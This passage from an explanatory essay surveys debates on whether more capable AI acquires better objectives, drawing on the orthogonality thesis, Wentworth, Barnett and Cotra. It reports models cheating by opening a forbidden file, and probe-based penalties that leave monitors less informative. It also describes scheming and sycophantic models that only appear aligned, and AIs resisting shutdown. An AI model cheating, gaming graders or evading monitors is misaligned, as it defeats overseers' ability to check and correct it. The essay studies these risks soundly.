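| Penalty from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a separate, frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

The drop in cheating cannot explain all of the improvement in honest solving. Even if every run that had previously opened the file had become an honest success, the rate would have risen only from 26% to 56%. Training must also have made the model better at the puzzles, or at working through tasks of this format.

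The model could distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones from the beginning, since a probe told them apart with a balanced accuracy of 98%. Newly trained probes reached 97–98% in every version the researchers tested after training. Ordinary training therefore taught the model to prefer the forbidden action even though it could still tell the two kinds apart. The distinction helped discourage cheating only when the reward depended on it. In one version, the reward used a distinction drawn by a separate frozen model instead of the model being trained.

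The choice of signal affected what the researchers could monitor afterwards. When training could also adjust the activations that the probe read, the original probe's accuracy fell to 57%, close to guessing, although the cheating had stopped. In the other versions, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. As with the words in Google's run, a sign that training acts on directly can become less informative. Fel and colleagues confirmed that the behaviour had changed by counting how often the model opened the file.

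Their measure of honesty covers only that file. The target in Countdown was always the lowest number in the range, and a model could earn the full reward by learning this pattern. Nobody had forbidden using the pattern, so a run that relied on it counted as honest. The designers could not have used the penalty or the honest-solving rate to determine whether a model would still succeed when the target lay elsewhere in the range.

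## Whether greater capability brings better objectives

The Countdown experiment changed a model's preference between two kinds of action but barely changed its ability to tell them apart. Researchers have argued for longer about the reverse case, whether a model's objective improves as its abilities grow. Some expect more capable models to form better versions of the concepts people want them to follow, which training can then use. Others expect them only to get better at pursuing whatever goals training gives them.

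### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and almost any such goal could in principle go with almost any level of intelligence. *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for the thesis roughly as follows:

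1. A capable mind could work out how to make vast numbers of tiny titanium cubes if someone paid it enough.
2. Another mind could do the same calculations but have them connected directly to its actions, so that it needs no payment.
3. That mind would be as good at making cubes as the first, and would make them for their own sake.
4. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

The second mind could get full marks in an ethics exam by calculating which action people would call right, but it wouldn't choose its own actions that way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to an alien that could learn to predict which jokes people find funny without enjoying any of them.

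*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* objects that an agent able to reason generally will work out that evolution is true, and that a vastly superhuman one might likewise work out that some things aren't worth doing. This assumes that there are facts about what is worth doing and that learning them would change what any agent pursues. The humour example challenges the second assumption, since knowing that a joke is funny doesn't make the alien laugh.

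Müller and Cannon raised a different problem in 2021. "Intelligence" can mean skill at achieving given goals, or a more general ability that might include questioning those goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the standard argument for existential risk from AI survives the distinction. One possible reason is that an agent has to judge its goals by some standard, and the obvious standard is the goals it already has.

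The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It contradicts Hibbard's unstated premise that an AI able to tell faces from pictures of faces will not confuse them in its goals. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, it doesn't establish how hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal. The arguments for convergence are about what training is likely to produce, so the thesis alone does not refute them.

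### Alignment by default

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave one of the best-known arguments for convergence in *Alignment By Default* (2020). It has five steps:

1. A model that predicts the world well must contain information about human values, because those values affect what people do.
2. That information could be scattered. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict the person's behaviour, but nobody could easily pick out the part of it that corresponds to the person's values.
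3. Real networks can't track every molecule, so they rely on summaries of whatever matters at a distance.
4. Human values probably have a summary of this kind, so a good predictor will represent them in a simple form.
5. A system trained on human feedback can then score well by using that representation, and may settle on it.

Wentworth calls a summary of something a natural abstraction if it keeps only the details that make a predictable difference at a distance. For example, a tree's height and species make a predictable difference to someone across a field, but the exact positions of its molecules don't. Many kinds of neural network have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees, which suggests that "tree" is a useful summary for most predictors.

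Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would represent human values simply. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that training on human feedback would produce an AI that pursued those values. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, and his overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. So even in this argument for convergence, most of the difficulty comes after the network has learned to represent human values. Wentworth later said that he had meant the things people value, such as other people, and raised his estimate that networks would represent those simply to at least 85%. He was less sure about values themselves.

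The second estimate is low because feedback is only a proxy for what people want. Wentworth's hope depends on feedback that is good enough to lead the system to its concept of human values, but too noisy to reveal exactly how people produced the feedback. He says that such a level of noise may not exist, and that most of the objectives people train on would miss it. Developers could try many objectives and keep the AIs that seem to behave well, but this would also select for AIs that only appear to.

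The possible benefit is large, because an AI that pursued the right concept could help design its successors without its errors growing from one generation to the next. But people would have no reliable way to tell it from an AI that aimed to look good, which would build successors that were better at looking good.

### Pointing to a concept

Wentworth treats connecting training to the right concept as a separate problem, called the pointers problem. People's goals refer to things in their own picture of the world, such as a friend's happiness, which nobody observes directly and which may have no exact counterpart in an AI's model. A training signal can depend only on what someone observes. Two states of the world that look the same, such as one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen, therefore receive the same reward, however differently people value them.

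A better understanding of what people want doesn't make an AI pursue it. For example, an AI might be trained to get someone to press a button as often as possible, and an engineer might promise to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The AI may know exactly what kind of plant the engineer wants and still supply one with side effects that no one will notice until after the engineer has pressed the button.

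Another researcher argued that the problem combines two separate difficulties, pointing to a concept and motivating an agent to act on it. If someone and an alien talk about happiness until they agree on what the word refers to, the pointing seems to have succeeded, but the alien may still not care whether anyone is happy. Wentworth replied that a shared concept makes a pointer possible but isn't itself a pointer, because people still need to specify the concept in a way that would get the AI to act on it.

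Part of this disagreement is about words, but it also depends on what the alien was like beforehand. If the alien already obeyed any request it understood, a one-sentence request would be enough, but if it responded only to rewards, people would have to reward exactly the right thing. Today's assistants are somewhere between the two. For example, GPT-5 mostly followed strict instructions against cheating but needed them spelled out.

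*The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises the further difficulty that a model learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. Its example is an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls to decide whether to eat meat. Someone answering today would have to guess which modern idea, such as the capacity to suffer, the question was really about. Directing an AI's planning towards a similarly rough concept might work for a while, but as the AI learned more, it could refine the concept in several ways, not all of which would suit the engineers who chose it.

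A commenter answered that language models are unusually good at following pointers in plain language, because predicting text requires working out what its writer means. For example, an engineer could ask a model for the decision that people would collectively want. The commenter conceded that other text in the prompt can easily disrupt this, as when a user gets a model to ignore its safety training.

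### Barnett's argument

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already solved part of the problem. His post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addresses researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Barnett separates three things that are easy to run together: an AI may understand human values, it may give people a usable statement of them, and it may care about them. His argument concerns the second:

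1. MIRI's researchers used to say that two tasks were hard: specifying a function that ranks outcomes as people would, and getting an AI to pursue it.
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and people can read its judgements.
3. A later model of this kind could therefore serve as the function.
4. So the first task is easier than MIRI expected, and its researchers should think alignment somewhat easier than they did.

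One of Barnett's examples is a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed a Disney film. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AIs to fail so badly at a task like that.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people. He said the difficulty had always been getting a particular goal into its preferences, rather than into its predictions. The complexity of human values mattered to him because a complicated goal is harder and more dangerous to instill than a simple one. Soares had likewise said that an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

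Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim he hadn't made. The post says explicitly that MIRI never thought getting an AI to understand human values was the obstacle, and that GPT-4 may not care about them. Barnett was arguing that people can question GPT-4 about human values and use its answers, whereas an AI could understand those values without telling anyone. He accepted another commenter's summary of the exchange, which was that human values once looked like a long message that would have to get into the AI intact, but a very short message telling it to ask GPT what is good might now be enough.

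One reply was that an equally short program could tell an AI to phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody regards this as a solution. Others thought the comparison unfair because a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack the context of its decision, while a language model built into the AI could share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning.

Barnett makes a good case that asking a model is an easier way to specify values than writing them down. But people can question reward models too, and formatting or a user's mistake could still sway the models' judgements. Whether the specification is good enough depends on its use. A judge as accurate as an ordinary person may be good enough for advice but not as the target of a powerful search for high scores. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than human accuracy, because Yudkowsky's early essays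 described the problem as capturing the judgements a person would make.

In the same exchange, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in the 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" that programmers have to give an AI its goals before they understand human values. The AI may later understand those values perfectly, but the programmers' "imperfect understanding remains the causal basis" of its actions. He argued that telling the AI in advance to adopt better values once it understands them doesn't help, because the programmers would have to code that instruction with the same imperfect understanding.

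Language models weaken one premise of this argument. Pretraining gives them human concepts before developers train them to behave in a particular way, so the developers can use those concepts from the start. A colleague of Yudkowsky's conceded that neither of them had expected such good language abilities so early. But language models don't affect the other premise, that understanding a value does not by itself lead an AI to adopt it.

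Some commenters doubted that anyone could tell whether GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences or also had them. Another said that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the problem was always to make powerful AIs care robustly. The commenter meant that these AIs should have no competing aims, should not shift from helping people to winning their approval, and should still behave well under much stronger optimisation. Models that resisted jailbreaks without extra filters would have been some evidence of this. Robust caring is a more useful standard than whether a model "really" cares, because researchers can test it with cases in which helping people and pleasing them require different actions.

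*If AIs are trained on human data*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, accepts that training on human writing makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but says that this doesn't help much. It compares the improvement to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds enormously but leaves them hopeless. Like Yudkowsky's count of the possible rules for recognising smiles, the comparison shows that the target is small but not that training will miss it, since training doesn't search at random. The comparison needs support from their separate claim that training tends to produce complicated and unintended drives, for which they cite the example of chatbots that seem to keep psychotic users psychotic.

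*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* also rejects the idea that getting some human values into an AI would give people a small share of the future. It argues that partly loading human values is not the same as loading all of them with a low weight. If an AI spent 1% of its resources on something like human happiness, but had actually learned to value smiling faces, people would get nothing they wanted from that 1%. Wentworth's argument answers this objection if human values form a single simple unit in the network, because training that finds the unit gets all of those values.

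### Which generalises further

The next disagreement is about what happens when an AI moves far beyond the situations it trained on. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that its capabilities will carry over and its alignment will not:

1. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so training on almost any of them pushes an AI towards general competence.
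2. General competence can serve many different objectives, and nothing comparable pushes an AI towards the objective its designers want.
3. Competence also gives an AI reasons to resist restrictions, for example because it can't achieve much if someone shuts it down.
4. So when an AI becomes generally competent, good behaviour that it learned earlier is likely to break down.

The first two steps describe a real asymmetry. An engineer with a false belief about how steel bends will have trouble with bridges, cranes and ships alike, and each failure is a chance to correct the belief. But if an engineer wants to build the wrong bridge, nothing may ever correct that aim. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that neural networks' bias toward simple solutions helps skilful behaviour generalise more than it helps behaviour that matches human values. On this view, an AI's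 confusion about what its supervisors want is not the main problem.

Soares's evidence is again human evolution, which produced people who understand genetic fitness without pursuing it. The comparison has a weakness, since our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to build on, while a pretrained model has concepts of honesty and helpfulness. A commenter on Soares's post added that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between AI development and evolution. The similarity between the two therefore can't show which methods will fail.

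Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models whose outputs they score, and sometimes are little more than a linear layer on top of a capable network. Checking a result also tends to be easier than producing it, as with mathematical proofs. Millidge concludes that the ability to judge outcomes should remain reliable further from the training data than the ability to produce them.

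His argument treats alignment as an ability to judge outcomes, and the other side rejects that step. A simple layer may be enough to read off a judgement because the network below it already represents what matters, but training still determines how that layer weighs quality against everything else. That weighting varied widely among the six reward models built on Llama 3.1, although they judged content about equally well. The comparison with proofs also works only where someone can check the result, and the owner of the diamond cannot check it.

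*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* tries to reconcile the two positions, partly by attributing them to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. People who keep checking an AI's work can apply their judgement to each new situation and correct the AI, but an AI that acts and learns largely alone has only its existing objective to guide it. The review is mostly pessimistic about the second case.

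Some experiments measure how far trained good behaviour spreads, though they use current models and so don't test Soares's prediction directly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained one model on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI. The two models behaved differently on tests close to the training material, but the difference shrank on less similar tests, and the two scored about the same on realistic chat and agent evaluations. OpenAI calls these early negative results and thinks other versions of the method might do better.

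Reinforcement learning has had broader effects. When researchers rewarded beneficial behaviour only in conversations about health, the model also became less prone to deception and reward hacking in other areas. Together, these results are modest evidence against both general claims, because how far good behaviour generalised seems to have depended on the training method.

Soares would not find good results on today's models reassuring. He wrote in advance that skill at answering moral questions is little evidence either way, and he expected models to improve on various measures of alignment before the breakdown. He acknowledged that, inconveniently, this means people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. It also means he can't take much support from bad results on today's models.

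### A better model of the grader

The arguments for convergence rely on capability improving a model's concept of what people want, but capability should also improve its concept of what earns a high score. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, compares three kinds of model that training might produce. A Saint aims to do what its developers want, a Sycophant aims to get their approval, and a Schemer has some other aim and behaves well for strategic reasons. All three could look the same in training. According to the interview summary *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, Cotra considers it an open question which one training would favour, but thinks a Sycophant or a Schemer may be simpler for training to reach than a Saint.

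For approval, the argument runs as follows:

1. The grader, whether a person or a program, usually rewards what people want but sometimes makes mistakes.
2. A more capable model can represent both what people want and what the grader rewards more accurately.
3. Where the two differ, following the grader earns more.
4. So greater capability can make either objective easier to learn, and training rewards the wrong one more.

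Pretraining may make the second concept easy to find. Human writing includes many descriptions of exams, performance targets and ways to cheat on them, and now also many of how developers train and grade AI. Wentworth's method works best if the system can't figure out how people produced its feedback, which becomes less likely as more of this text is written.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the outcome could depend on the comparison between the two concepts. Imagine a learner that chooses whichever concept gives the shortest total description of its training labels. The description has two parts: the bits needed to pick the concept out of what the model already represents, and the bits needed to encode the labels given that concept. Let *V* be the cost of picking out what people want, and *G* the cost of picking out what the grader rewards. With predictable mistakes on 2% of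 labels, as in the diamond example, going by what people want costs about 0.14 bits per label, while modelling the grader perfectly costs almost none. After *n* labels, the grader's concept gives the shorter description if

0.14*n* > *G* − *V*.

The first row below is a starting point, and in every other row the model has become better at representing both concepts:

| Change in the model | *V* (bits) | *G* (bits) | Labels before the grader's concept wins |
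|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 3,000 | about 7,100 |
| Both costs fall by 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | about 7,100 |
| Both costs halve | 1,000 | 1,500 | about 3,500 |
| *V* falls much more | 500 | 2,900 | about 17,000 |
| *G* falls much more | 1,500 | 1,000 | none |

Greater ability can therefore delay the switch to the grader's concept, bring it forward or make no difference. We could not tell which just from knowing that *V* had fallen from 2,000 to 1,000 bits. A commenter on Barnett's post wrote, more generally, that the outcome depends on how complex each objective is relative to what the model already knows. Results in the grammar experiments similarly depended on relative extractability.

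Better grading helps even if the model stays the same. In the first row, cutting the grader's predictable mistakes from 2% to 0.2% would raise the number of labels from about 7,100 to about 48,000. Random mistakes matter much less, as they did for students learning from a weak supervisor. Real training doesn't minimise description length exactly, and a network may mix the two concepts, so the calculation shows only why the model's level of ability is not enough to predict the result.

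### Trends with scale

If capability brings better objectives, larger models in the same family should rely more on the intended feature relative to the proxy. The argument about the grader makes no single prediction, but it does imply that the proxy's influence may grow with size too. The decision models that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested on phone tasks allow a comparison, because the researchers measured both influences. Adding the effect of the logged action to that of the claim gives the total effect of the record:

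| Model | Effect of the screen | Total effect of the record | Screen's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-0.8B | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0% |
| Kev-4B | 0.09 | 0.52 | 15% |
| Kev-9B | 0.34 | 0.51 | 40% |
| decider-2b | 0.02 | 1.27 | 2% |
| decider-4b | 0.05 | 1.90 | 3% |
| decider-12b | 0.21 | 1.66 | 11% |

The screen's share rose with model size in both families, which moderately supports convergence. But between the smallest and middle models, the record's influence grew more than the screen's. A test of only those four models would have shown them getting better at detecting failure while the false record's influence on their decisions also grew.

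Other comparisons within model families give mixed results. Users' mistakes swayed the larger Skywork-Qwen reward model less than the smaller one, which supports convergence, but this compares only two models. Greater size did not reduce OLMo-2's reliance on sentence structure or improve the yes-or-no answers in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. Both results count against a general rule that reliance on the intended feature grows with size, though the second may reflect the answer format more than a competing concept.

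The weak-to-strong experiments come closest to testing the argument about the grader. Larger student models copied fewer of a weak supervisor's errors, which is consistent with convergence, but their advantage over the supervisor nearly vanished once the prompt included the supervisor's opinion. Their ability to do the task had not changed, so this is fairly strong evidence that the relative ease of learning the right answers and the supervisor's errors matters more than the level of ability. It does not show how quickly larger models learn to predict a human grader's mistakes when the prompt doesn't include the grader's opinion. To find out, researchers would need to train several sizes of one model with the same flawed grader, and measure how easily each size could learn the grader's mistakes and how easily it could learn the right answers.
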